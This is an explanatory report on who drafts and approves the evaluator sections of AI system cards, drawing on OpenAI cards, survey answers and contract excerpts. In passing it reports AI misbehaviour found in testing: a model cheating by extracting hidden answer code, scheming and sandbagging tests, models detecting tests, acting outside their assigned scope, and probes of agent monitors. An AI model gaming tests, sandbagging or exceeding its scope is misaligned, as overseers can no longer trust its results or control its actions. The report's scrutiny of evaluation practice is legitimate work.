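# Who writes and approves the accounts of external tests in AI system cards

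## What is an evaluator section, and how does a finding get into it?

A system card is the document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers topics including jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), health advice and whether the company's models could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 centres on evaluations that the company ran before release. The developer writes the card, publishes it on its own website and can change it afterwards. For example, OpenAI added a passage on automated attacks to the GPT-5.6 card on August 3, 2026, more than three weeks after publishing it.

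Most of the tests in a card are the developer's own, but developers also let outsiders test a model before release. An external evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety claims. The card's evaluator section describes what that organisation did and found, often in only a few paragraphs.

These paragraphs are short but important, because readers have reason to discount a company's verdict on its own product and less reason to discount an outsider's. OpenAI makes this case in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), writing that outside assessors provide "additional protections against self-confirmation". If the developer words the outsider's finding, some of that protection depends on how faithfully it does so.

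The practice goes back to March 2023, when OpenAI appended a system card to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In the card, OpenAI said it had engaged more than 50 outside experts. It gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, early access to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new machines and acquire resources without human help. ARC's tasks included setting up a language model on a new server and hiring people online for small jobs. OpenAI reported that the model was ineffective at replicating itself in this way. It also reported that the test was limited because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task) and never had the version that OpenAI released.

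ARC's evaluation team also tested Anthropic's Claude, and in December 2023 it became a separate organisation, METR. METR later published a post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, to say that it had not audited either model. It described the work as informal pilots under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. METR's online list of model evaluations now has 15 entries, from GPT-4 and Claude to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR did 12 of them in partnership with a developer, and the other three, on Chinese models, without the companies' involvement.

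### The evaluators

Six organisations matter most for what follows.

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures how much AI agents can do on a computer by themselves, up to fully autonomous AI research, and more recently whether they might take actions that no human intended.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, which includes deceiving overseers, sabotaging work and "sandbagging", or doing badly in a test on purpose.
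- Irregular is a security lab that tests how well models can hack, including whether they can find unknown flaws in current software and hardware.
- SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic biological risk, tests models on virology, molecular biology and the planning of long scientific tasks.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British government, tests hacking ability, chemical and biological misuse, the strength of safeguards and the tendency of models to sabotage safety research.
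- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, concentrates on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

Every evaluator except CAISI has at least one section in the part of the GPT-5.6 card on dangerous capabilities and misalignment. There are seven such sections because UK AISI has three, one each on hacking, sabotage and how easily people can monitor the model.

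Evaluators have different financial relationships with the companies. OpenAI offers every outside assessor money or free use of its models, and says that neither depends on the results. Some assessors decline. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free model access from them.

The British institute is backed by the government but has no power over releases. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published under its earlier name, the UK AI Safety Institute, states that the institute is not a regulator, does not aim to certify any system as "safe" and will publish only a selection of its results. A later UK government factsheet describes tests before and after deployment, with the findings going to developers so that they can strengthen their safeguards.

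The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessments in which outsiders use their own methods from those in which they check the developer's tests and reasoning. The seven GPT-5.6 sections mostly report outsiders' own tests. For gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, OpenAI asked outsiders to check its methods, because few organisations outside the large labs have the infrastructure to repeat its experiments. It then recorded which of the assessors' recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the rest.

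### From checkpoint to card

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, is a convenient example to follow because METR and OpenAI each published an account of it.

METR's work began with access to the final checkpoint, or saved version, of the model before release. According to METR (2026), OpenAI also supplied a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual refusals), the model's raw chain of thought (its reasoning before it answers), a guide to setting up the tests, and updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Such agreements can cover more than the developer's trade secrets. OpenAI's sample terms also treat an evaluator's own results from an unreleased model as confidential. METR restricts information internally too. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels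 of confidentiality, and at the strictest end only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with.

This access was fairly generous. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators can often do little more than query a model and read its output, and that they get days rather than weeks to do it. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

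METR then tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The attempt went wrong because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, by METR's definition, more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

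METR endorsed none of these figures. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The finding that had to reach the public therefore combined a failed measurement, a high rate of cheating and a conclusion based partly on the developer's own data.

The evaluator normally reports to the developer in private before anything is published. This step is rarely visible to the public, but METR's earlier test of GPT-5 provides an example. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, mentioned in an online comment that METR had shared an interim report with OpenAI on August 1, 2025. METR published its evaluation on August 7. Sato's comment also listed what METR had left out of the public version: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning,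 and some context around the interim report. Removing confidential or dangerous detail from a text before publication is called redaction. Sato added that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions. A public note on whether the removed material mattered is called a redaction statement.

OpenAI then published the GPT-5.6 card on July 9, 2026. METR's section consists of a link to METR's full report and one paragraph that OpenAI labels as its own summary. The paragraph includes the unusually high rate of cheating, METR's view that the time-horizon result was not robust, and METR's judgement about automated research.

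The last possible step is for the evaluator to write and publish a report under its own name. In this case, METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol came earlier, on June 26, thirteen days before the date on the card. OpenAI points to similar reports by Apollo Research on its o1 model and by Irregular on GPT-5. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. But a separate report isn't guaranteed, and without one the evaluator section may be the only public account of the test.

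### Who reviews whose text

"Reviewed before publication" can mean two quite different things in this setting.

A developer may review the evaluator's own report. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before it was published, which METR understood as a check for confidential material. OpenAI says it generally conducts such reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

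It can also mean that the evaluator reviews the developer's summary. In the same example, METR would read OpenAI's paragraph about METR's work in the draft system card and check whether it was fair. A reader who knows that OpenAI approved METR's post still doesn't know whether METR approved OpenAI's paragraph.

The main subject here is the evaluator's review of the summary. The summary has the evaluator's name on it and appears in the document people consult when a model comes out, so readers can mistake an error or a slanted phrase in it for the evaluator's opinion. The developer's review of the evaluator's own report also matters, because the report lets readers check the summary. For instance, METR's three estimates in hours are in METR's post but not in OpenAI's paragraph. A developer that can withhold or trim the report therefore has some control over how well readers can check its summary.

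An evaluator's say over the summary can be weak or strong. If OpenAI had sent METR the paragraph a few days before release as a courtesy, METR would have had advance sight, which means seeing the draft without any power to change it. If METR had then put on record that it approved the wording, that would have been sign-off. An approval right is stronger, because it is a contractual power to stop another party's publication or require changes to it. The approval right in OpenAI's sample contract terms belongs to OpenAI and applies to what the evaluator publishes.

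An evaluator can also respond publicly to a developer's text. The best examples so far concern risk reports, in which a developer states how much risk it thinks its models pose. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published a review of the February 11, 2026 version, then a second review of a revised version it received on March 3. METR expected Anthropic to make the public version match the revised one in content, "though not necessarily in exact wording", and said it would update its review if any change materially affected its opinions. METR's *Updates* page lists three more reviews of Anthropic risk reports between May and November 2026. An evaluator makes a statement of agreement and dissent when it publishes which of a developer's claims it accepts, doubts or rejects.

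An embedded assessment goes further, giving outsiders employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. METR has come close to this with two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, the second together with an employee of Redwood Research. In each, the testers spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents.

Reviewing a risk report differs slightly from reviewing an evaluator section, however. In a risk report, the developer argues its own case, and an outsider who disagrees can say so separately without expecting the developer to change the report. An evaluator section is the developer's account of someone else's work, so the evaluator has a better claim to be consulted on the wording.

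## Who writes the evaluator sections of recent system cards?

OpenAI's recent system cards describe each evaluator's work in the third person ("Apollo found", "UK AISI judges") and almost never state who drafted the passage or whether the evaluator checked it. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), the GPT-5.6 card (July 2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) together contain 22 sections on tests by named evaluators. Only the section on METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol names its author, OpenAI. None has a by-line or a sign-off from the evaluator.

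These three cards all come from OpenAI, so they cannot establish how Anthropic, Google or anyone else handles these passages. They also aren't OpenAI's latest, as its *Deployment safety* page lists later cards and addenda, including one for GPT-6 Cyber. But SecureBio, Irregular, UK AISI and Apollo Research appear in all three cards, which came out within five months, so a reader can see how sentences changed from one card to the next.

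### The three cards compared

The GPT-5.5 card has seven evaluator sections, two each for CAISI and UK AISI and one each for SecureBio, Irregular and Apollo. The GPT-5.6 card has eight. Seven cover capabilities and misalignment, and a short one covers UK AISI's attempts to get past the model's safeguards. The Astra card has seven on Astra itself, two each for UK AISI and SecureBio and one each for Apollo, Irregular and Gray Swan. Gray Swan tests whether malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads can hijack the agent. METR and CAISI, which had sections in earlier cards, have none on Astra.

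OpenAI also reports tests by outsiders it does not name. For GPT-5.6 and for Astra, it used four private red-teaming organisations, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. For GPT-5.5, it mentions expert red-teamers and external campaigns without saying how many. OpenAI's account of these tests is the only one, and readers cannot check it with the testers because they are unnamed.

| | GPT-5.5 card (April) | GPT-5.6 card (July) | GPT-6 Astra card (September) |
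|---|---|---|---|
| Named evaluators, with number of sections | CAISI 2, UK AISI 2, SecureBio 1, Irregular 1, Apollo 1 | UK AISI 4, SecureBio 1, Irregular 1, METR 1, Apollo 1 | UK AISI 2, SecureBio 2, Apollo 1, Irregular 1, Gray Swan 1 |
| Unnamed outside testers | Expert red-teamers, number not given | Four private organisations | Four private organisations |
| How the evaluator appears | Third person | Third person | Third person, with one unclear "we" |
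| Full sentences quoted from the evaluator | None | None | None |
| Stated author | None | OpenAI, for the METR section only | None |
| Stated check or approval by the evaluator | None | None | None |
| Mention of the evaluator's own report on this model | None | METR's only | None |

These sections put quotation marks around single terms, such as "covert action" and "cheating", but never around a full sentence of an evaluator's findings. In the GPT-5.5 card, the only link in an evaluator section goes to Irregular's page about CyScenarioBench, one of its sets of hacking tests. In July, OpenAI linked to two of Irregular's benchmark pages. These pages explain how Irregular tests models in general, so readers can't use them to check whether OpenAI has described a particular result fairly.

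### The labelled exception

OpenAI makes the authorship of the METR section clear in one short sentence, which labels the text as OpenAI's own summary.

The summary also keeps the two organisations' views apart. It uses "reported" and "judged" for METR's findings and "We believe" for OpenAI's explanation that the model's cheating may reflect better instruction-following and training meant to make the model more persistent. OpenAI adds that the result broadly agrees with its internal experiments. Readers wondering whether METR agrees with the explanation know to check METR's report. The label still does not indicate whether METR saw the summary before publication.

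None of the three cards has a passage marked as the evaluator's own writing, and OpenAI does not say that an evaluator reviewed any section. In the GPT-5.6 and Astra cards, however, OpenAI explains that it scored a set of SecureBio's virology questions according to SecureBio's "preferred settings", which give a model credit only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect ones. OpenAI could report SecureBio's view of the wording just as briefly.

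### What the pronouns show

OpenAI uses "we" for itself throughout its cards, so a "we" or "our" in an evaluator section is good evidence that OpenAI wrote at least that sentence. Seven of the 22 sections contain a clear example. It is usually in the opening lines, where OpenAI explains the arrangement, for instance that it "collaborated with" CAISI or gave UK AISI early access. The findings that follow are in the third person. In SecureBio's section on Astra's biological capabilities, the only example is "our production safeguard classifiers", the filters that OpenAI turned off for the test.

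It's unclear who ran the tests in the Gray Swan section, let alone who wrote them up. OpenAI writes that "we also ran" them in collaboration with Gray Swan, and then that Gray Swan evaluated the model.

Fourteen sections have no first-person pronoun at all. That leaves one, on UK AISI's alignment tests of Astra, where "we" could mean either organisation.

UK AISI tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, where the model sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned scope and often reasoned that its surroundings might be simulated. If it misbehaved only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the result would be weaker evidence about its behaviour in the real world. A sentence beginning "We note" then gives a reason not to take much comfort from this: in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting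 out of scope. The following sentence refers to "AISI" in the third person.

If UK AISI wrote "We note", the warning comes from a government evaluator, and OpenAI forgot to change the pronoun. If OpenAI wrote it, the list introduced as UK AISI's key findings includes a comment from the developer. OpenAI uses the same phrase about its own tests elsewhere in the card, which slightly favours OpenAI as the writer, but this is still a guess.

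Mentions of OpenAI in the third person are weaker clues. In April and July, the section on UK AISI's safeguard tests ends with a promise that OpenAI "remains committed to working with UK AISI on safeguards". In a document that otherwise uses "we", the third person could mean that UK AISI drafted the section or that the two sides agreed on the text. But OpenAI also refers to itself by name in the Astra card when it describes its own research on monitoring, so the third person may not indicate who wrote the section.

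### What "found" and "judged" can establish

Reporting verbs help a reader tell whose opinion a sentence contains. In the GPT-5.5 card, "Apollo found", "UK AISI judges" and "Irregular therefore believes" each attribute a conclusion to an evaluator, which could object publicly if the attribution were false. Other phrases commit the evaluator to less. OpenAI opens the July section on monitoring with "UK AISI's results suggest", which could introduce either the institute's own conclusion or OpenAI's reading of the institute's data.

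Some sentences have no attribution. In April, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had not done badly on purpose in Apollo's sandbagging tests, but cautioned that "interpretation is complicated" because the model often said it was being tested. Either Apollo or OpenAI may have raised this problem. The July section on Apollo's tests reported Apollo's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol often misunderstood what a test was measuring, then added without attribution that this suggests a form of "metagaming". OpenAI uses that word as the heading for a set of its own tests in the same card. The July section on UK AISI's alignment tests also includes an unattributed overall verdict that begins "Taken together".

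Clearly attributing a finding to an external evaluator doesn't show who drafted the sentence reporting it. In April, OpenAI stated that Apollo "did not find evidence" that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially elevated risk of catastrophic harm through scheming, compared with earlier models. Apollo could have supplied that exact sentence, or it could have written "we did not find evidence" and left OpenAI to change the pronoun. OpenAI could also have written the sentence itself after reading a much longer report, with or without corrections from Apollo.

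The difference matters most for small qualifying words. "Substantially" leaves room for a modest increase in risk. Readers should take that reservation seriously if Apollo chose the word, but it may be only a habit of style if OpenAI chose it while condensing a longer text. By July, "substantially elevated risk of catastrophic harm via scheming" had become "substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming", and readers cannot tell whether Apollo made the change between the two cards.

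Some findings also appear outside the evaluator sections, where it is much clearer who wrote the text. UK AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem Astra could solve without writing out any reasoning. The evaluator section reports a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, with the caveat that Astra's figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training. In its own discussion of monitoring, OpenAI says this work suggests an increase of "about an order of magnitude". That phrase is clearly OpenAI's paraphrase, but the fuller passage in the evaluator section could be UK AISI's text or another, more careful paraphrase.

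### Traces of the evaluators' own wording

Comparing the cards with each other and with the evaluators' own publications gives better evidence than the verbs do, and suggests that at least some of the language came from the evaluators.

In April, OpenAI credited Apollo with a definition of covert action as behaviour that "strategically misrepresents, omits, or conceals" things that would matter to users or developers. The definition appears word for word in Apollo's section of the Astra card, without credit or quotation marks. If Apollo wrote the April wording, OpenAI has printed an evaluator's words without marking them as such.

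Irregular's wording matches OpenAI's more closely. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is Irregular's own account of the test, so "we" there means Irregular. It describes an evaluation "across three offensive cybersecurity evaluation suites" and names them, ending with "our Atomic Challenges suite". OpenAI's list in the Astra card is identical except that it has "Irregular's" instead of "our". OpenAI had already used the sentence in July, with a different model's name. The two texts clearly have a common source, but the match doesn't show whether Irregular supplied the sentence in July and reused it in September, or borrowed a sentence that OpenAI wrote.

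The UK AISI sections also repeat wording. In April, OpenAI reported the institute's view that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small company networks with weak security, giving as examples "no active defenses, minimal security monitoring, and slow response capabilities". The same list appeared in July with the British spelling "defences". The July section on monitoring also has "incentivised", "summarising" and "favourable" alongside the American "behavior". An American edit of a British draft would explain the mixture. However, spelling is an unreliable guide to who wrote a section, because OpenAI's account of its own biology tests in the Astra card contains the phrase "whilst evading host defences".

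SecureBio's section in the GPT-5.5 card contains what looks like an editing mistake. Two consecutive sentences state that SecureBio had access with certain filters disabled "for the duration of the assessment". The filters are "API-level content filtering" in the first and "system level biological risk content filters" in the second. Someone apparently rewrote the description and forgot to delete the original. OpenAI kept the second description in July. The section seems to have gone through at least two versions, but either organisation could have asked for the change.

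Some of the wording attributed to an evaluator may also come from the developer. OpenAI sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are, and one of its tests for "High" cybersecurity capability is whether a model removes bottlenecks to hacking operations by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". According to the GPT-5.5 card, Irregular "believes" that the model may remove some bottlenecks in this way, and the card repeats OpenAI's phrase word for word. Irregular may have assessed the model against OpenAI's definition, which would be reasonable to ask of an evaluator, or OpenAI may have put Irregular's conclusion into its own terms. A reader can count the sentence as independent support for OpenAI's classification only if Irregular assessed the model against that definition.

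Several sections contain information that almost certainly came from the evaluator. SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released version of GPT-5.5. UK AISI expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to turn up weaknesses like those it had already found. In the Astra card, UK AISI "makes no claims about the overall monitorability of the model", a disclaimer an evaluator might well ask for. These statements show that the evaluators gave OpenAI information that it passed on, but not that anyone at SecureBio or UK AISI read the finished section.

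OpenAI can also change a card after any such reading. It revised the Astra card on September 9, 22 and 29. The first two revisions changed the alignment part, which contains one section on UK AISI's work and one on Apollo's. In its change log, OpenAI describes revisions to its own tests and explanations and does not mention the evaluators, so the sections on their work presumably stayed the same.

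### Uneven detail about the tests

OpenAI gives several basic facts, including authorship, for some external tests and omits them for others. The GPT-5.5 card has exact dates for SecureBio's work, April 2 to 9, but none for CAISI's or Irregular's. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gives a starting date and approximate length for the four unnamed red-teaming organisations' work, but no dates for any named evaluator. For Astra, it reports that Apollo had three days and, on two of them, fast access to a version that showed its reasoning. UK AISI's section on monitoring mentions only a "limited amount of testing time".

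The sections also vary in how much space they give to limitations. Both UK AISI sections in the Astra card end with a paragraph headed "Limitations", and Apollo's section explains why the low rates of misbehaviour it reports are weak evidence of good alignment. Irregular's section has no such paragraph. These differences could reflect what each evaluator sent, what OpenAI cut, or real differences between the tests.

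Developers' reports on their own tests are also uneven. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares several companies' reports of chemical and biological tests with STREAM, a set of criteria for reporting such evaluations. The report on OpenAI's o3 model fully or partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory knowledge, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, no test's description met more than 5 of 19 criteria, and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 the best met 11 of 23. Developers sometimes reported the same benchmark differently, including SecureBio's virology test. The scores measure how fully a company describes a test and don't show who wrote the description, but they suggest that missing information is common across the industry and not limited to the evaluator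 sections.

Gaps like these make it harder to compare one card with the next. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 19 of 197 challenges (about 10%) in FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real software and devices. In September, it reported the same model's score as 34 of 226 (15%). OpenAI had said in July that the number of challenges depended on which devices were available, but it did not explain the rise. Irregular also reports 34 of 226, so OpenAI does not seem to have miscopied the figure.

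A SecureBio result moved in the opposite direction. On a test of whether AI agents can reproduce biological models from published papers, the July card reported 85% for the "railfree" version of GPT-5.6, while the September card reported 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of six tasks. The version tested or the choice of tasks may explain the drop, but OpenAI did not say, and it mentioned no SecureBio report that readers could check.

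## Do evaluators approve the wording before it is published?

In three rounds of a survey published between July 2025 and July 2026, no AI developer reported that an evaluator must approve the developer's summary before release. OpenAI came closest. It said it shows evaluators its summaries in advance and agrees on some passages with them, but decides itself what goes into a system card.

The survey comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, which uses the answers to help grade AI companies on safety. In the July 2025 edition, it asked which publication arrangements had applied to outside evaluators' findings on each company's most capable public model. Companies could tick as many of these as they liked:

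- The evaluator may publish without the company's approval once the model is out.
- The evaluator may publish after the company has reviewed the text and possibly redacted it.
- The company has promised in advance to reproduce an independently written report, without redactions, in its model card (another name for a system card).
- The company publishes the report after reviewing and possibly redacting it.
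- The company provides its own summary of the key findings.
- The findings stay internal.
- Some other arrangement applies, which the company describes.

If a company promised to reproduce the evaluator's report unredacted, the card would contain the evaluator's own text instead of a paraphrase. But the survey has no box for whether an evaluator sees the company's summary or can object to it, so the only evidence is in the comments that companies chose to add.

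OpenAI ticked four boxes in July 2025 and commented on each. Evaluators may publish freely if they test the released model independently, but they need OpenAI's approval to publish results from before the release. OpenAI also publishes excerpts from evaluators' reports, "mutually agreed upon or written", and has "the final say" on the content of system cards. It sometimes writes its own summary, which it shares with the evaluator before release.

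"Mutually agreed upon or written" is ambiguous. The two sides may agree on every excerpt, or they may agree on some while OpenAI writes the rest. Either way, the answer helps explain why some sections of OpenAI's cards seem to contain evaluators' own phrases, but readers can't tell from it which arrangement applied to Apollo, SecureBio or any other evaluator.

Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, ticked the first four boxes, including the promise of an unredacted report. No other company made that promise in any of the three rounds. However, Zhipu AI also wrote that it intended to share its model with evaluators it preferred not to name, so the promise may have covered tests that hadn't happened yet. The promise also seems to conflict with Zhipu AI's tick for publication after possible redaction, unless different evaluators had different terms.

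xAI replied that it had commissioned no external tests before release, so it had no publication terms to report. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) lists no response from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or DeepSeek.

### Later answers

More companies answered the next two rounds, published in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* in December 2025 and July 2026. The list of publication arrangements stayed the same, so the answers are easy to compare.

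| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agreed excerpts and own summaries, with OpenAI having the final say; summaries shared before release | Same, with summaries shared to confirm accuracy | Same, and some findings stay internal |
| Anthropic | No response | Own summary; evaluators may publish after review | Same |
| Google DeepMind | No response | Own summary, with the company having the final say | Same |
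| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | Promise of an unredacted report, among other terms | Evaluators may publish without approval | No external tests |
| xAI | No external tests | Evaluators may publish after review | No response |
| Meta | No response | No response | Tests reported, publication terms not specified |

OpenAI used the same sentence about the final say in all three rounds. In December it added that it shares summaries with evaluators "to confirm factual accuracy", which is narrower than asking for their approval.

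Anthropic ticked the same two boxes in both later rounds. It made no comment on publication terms in the form it returned for the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) or in its 2026 answer. The survey therefore doesn't show whether evaluators see Anthropic's summary before release. According to the December index, when UK AISI and Apollo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, they sent Anthropic summaries of their initial findings so that it could try to reproduce the findings.

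Google DeepMind answered that it publishes high-level summaries and, like OpenAI, has the final say, but it did not mention showing them to evaluators. The Future of Life Institute also describes how the company handled external tests of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Google DeepMind's own experts received the evaluators' analyses and raw data, rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. An evaluator could therefore lose control of its conclusion before anyone drafts a summary, because the company's experts have already decided how serious its finding is. Google DeepMind named Apollo Research and two security firms, Dreadnode and Vaultis, in its survey answer, but its technical report on the model did not name the evaluators, so readers of that report alone would not have known whom to ask.

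In December 2025, Z.ai reported one evaluator, an academy under China's industry ministry, which could publish without Z.ai's approval. The Future of Life Institute praised the company for letting evaluators publish "without censorship". By July 2026, Z.ai was reporting that it had commissioned no external tests of its latest model, so there were no results from commissioned tests to publish.

Meta answered for the first time in 2026 and named eight outside organisations, including Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio, but its terms for publishing their findings are unknown. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond.

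The institute surveys companies, so its survey has no answers from the British and American government institutes. The closest evidence is OpenAI's 2026 comment that some evaluators prefer not to share their full findings publicly, "such as some forms of government testing" by CAISI and UK AISI. This is OpenAI's account of what the institutes want, and it leaves open whether either institute approves the shorter text that OpenAI publishes about its work. If the full findings stay unpublished, approval of that text would matter more than usual, because readers would have nothing to compare it with.

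In all of these answers, companies are describing their own conduct, and a company that ticks several boxes doesn't have to say which evaluators each one applies to. Still, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both volunteered that they have the final say, which is useful evidence because a company hoping for a good grade has little reason to admit it.

### Why advance sight is not sign-off

When OpenAI shares a summary with an evaluator before release, the evaluator can point out mistakes, and OpenAI would usually have good reason to correct them. But three things would have to be true before a reader could treat seeing a draft as approving it.

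To approve the wording, the evaluator would have to reply. If OpenAI sends a paragraph on Monday and publishes it on Wednesday without hearing back, the evaluator may have been satisfied, busy or unable to get its colleagues to agree in time. In its survey answers, OpenAI gives no minimum notice period and doesn't explain what happens if an evaluator objects.

The evaluator would also have to check the overall impression the summary gives. A check for factual accuracy catches a wrong number, a wrong date or a result credited to the wrong model, but it may miss a summary that gives a false impression even though every sentence is true. For example, a card that gave only METR's lowest time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 11.3 hours, would be accurate but misleading, because METR endorsed none of its estimates. The paragraph OpenAI published avoided this problem.

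Finally, the evaluator would need to approve the whole section as published, because OpenAI makes the final decision on what to publish even when the two have agreed on an excerpt. OpenAI could print only two of three agreed sentences, or put all three under a heading the evaluator has never seen. Somebody would also need to record the approval where readers can find it. The three OpenAI cards contain no such record, so readers can't distinguish a passage the evaluator agreed to from one it disliked and failed to change.

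Illinois SB 315 requires sign-off in a related setting. As the Future of Life Institute summarises it, large AI developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028, to check whether they have met their obligations under their safety frameworks. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results, and the developer posts a redacted copy with a high-level summary. Readers will know that the auditor stands behind the report. The summary is not signed, so readers could still question whether the auditor approved its wording, but they will have most of the report to check it against.

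### What the contracts allow

OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with evaluators in November 2025. These excerpts are the best public evidence of what an unhappy evaluator could do, and they deal almost entirely with what the evaluator may publish.

The first excerpt lets the evaluator use its work for non-commercial research and academic publication if it doesn't disclose OpenAI's confidential information without written permission and submits the text to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before publishing it. The excerpt doesn't limit OpenAI to its stated grounds of confidentiality and accuracy, and it sets no deadline for a reply. Some evaluators may not own their work, since the excerpt covers cases in which OpenAI "licenses back" the right to use it.

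The definition of confidential information includes OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs and anything the evaluator created or discovered by using them. A model counts as unreleased if the public can't use it when the evaluator proposes to publish, so this particular restriction stops applying to the version that OpenAI launches on the day it launches. It still applies to earlier checkpoints and to versions without the usual refusals, which may never be released. Evaluators often rely on those versions because it's hard to tell what a model could do when it refuses to help.

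A second excerpt goes further and makes all of the evaluator's work product confidential, whichever model it came from. The few standard exceptions include information that becomes public through no fault of the evaluator.

The agreement also makes its own terms confidential, so an evaluator might break it by telling a journalist whether the evaluator had any right to approve OpenAI's summary. By publishing the excerpts, OpenAI has presumably freed evaluators to discuss those passages in general. Whether a particular evaluator signed them, or negotiated something better, may still be secret.

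The third excerpt is somewhat less restrictive. Confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. A researcher does not need approval to publish non-commercial work based on the publicly available version of a model. The researcher may also disclose what a law or court order requires, but must allow OpenAI to take part in the proceedings.

This last excerpt uses the term "Researcher" where the first two use "Supplier", so the three probably come from at least two different agreements. OpenAI calls them illustrative, and METR, Apollo or a government institute may not work under all of them. Embedded assessments, which involve much deeper access, may have different terms.

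None of the excerpts gives the evaluator a right to see, correct or veto what OpenAI writes about it. The full agreements might contain such a right, but it probably isn't standard, because OpenAI chose these excerpts to explain its terms on publication and review, and the right would have been an obvious one to include.

### What an evaluator can do about a misleading paraphrase

An evaluator that has signed terms like these might receive a draft section a few days before release. If the draft gives one of its estimates but leaves out the warning that the estimate is unreliable, the evaluator has roughly four options.

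The evaluator's easiest option is to ask for a change. OpenAI already shares summaries for comment, and adding a sentence takes little effort, so a reasonable request may well succeed. But OpenAI can refuse. If the number is right, it can reply that the draft is factually accurate, and the published terms give the evaluator no grounds to insist on more. The evaluator may also hesitate to press the point if it hopes to test the next model, since none of the published terms guarantees it access. Because the exchange is private, readers can't tell whether OpenAI accepted or refused a correction.

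The evaluator could instead ask OpenAI to leave the paraphrase out of the card. This would stop readers from treating it as the evaluator's view, but OpenAI presumably has the final say on this request too, and none of the excerpts includes a right to withdraw. California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the extent of outside evaluators' involvement when they release a new frontier model, so OpenAI might still have to mention the test.

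If OpenAI agreed, the public would lose the most. The evaluator's results would remain confidential, and the card would omit the finding along with the bad summary of it. If the finding was unwelcome to the developer, the evaluator's protest would perversely remove bad news from the card. Readers would not recognise the missing section as a protest, because an evaluator can be absent for other reasons. The GPT-5.5 card, for instance, has no METR section, and OpenAI says in the 2026 survey that METR had limited capacity and was giving priority to a longer joint project.

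The evaluator could restore the warning in its own words by seeking approval to publish its own report. Some evaluators have published their own work, and in 2026 OpenAI added UK AISI and SecureBio to its examples. But the evaluator has to write a second document, perhaps with a small team that has already moved on to another model, and it needs written permission from the company whose summary it wants to correct. If approval takes three weeks, most people who read the card on launch day will never see the correction.

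If the evaluator posted a single sentence after release saying that the card leaves out an important limitation of its test, it could disclose confidential work. The evaluator can presumably discuss what is in OpenAI's published summary, but the limitation is not in it. Even "we do not think this reflects our findings" reveals something about those findings. A cautious lawyer would probably tell the evaluator to ask OpenAI first, so the evaluator would again need written approval. Under the third excerpt, the evaluator could wait two years, but by then OpenAI would probably have released several newer models and few people would care.

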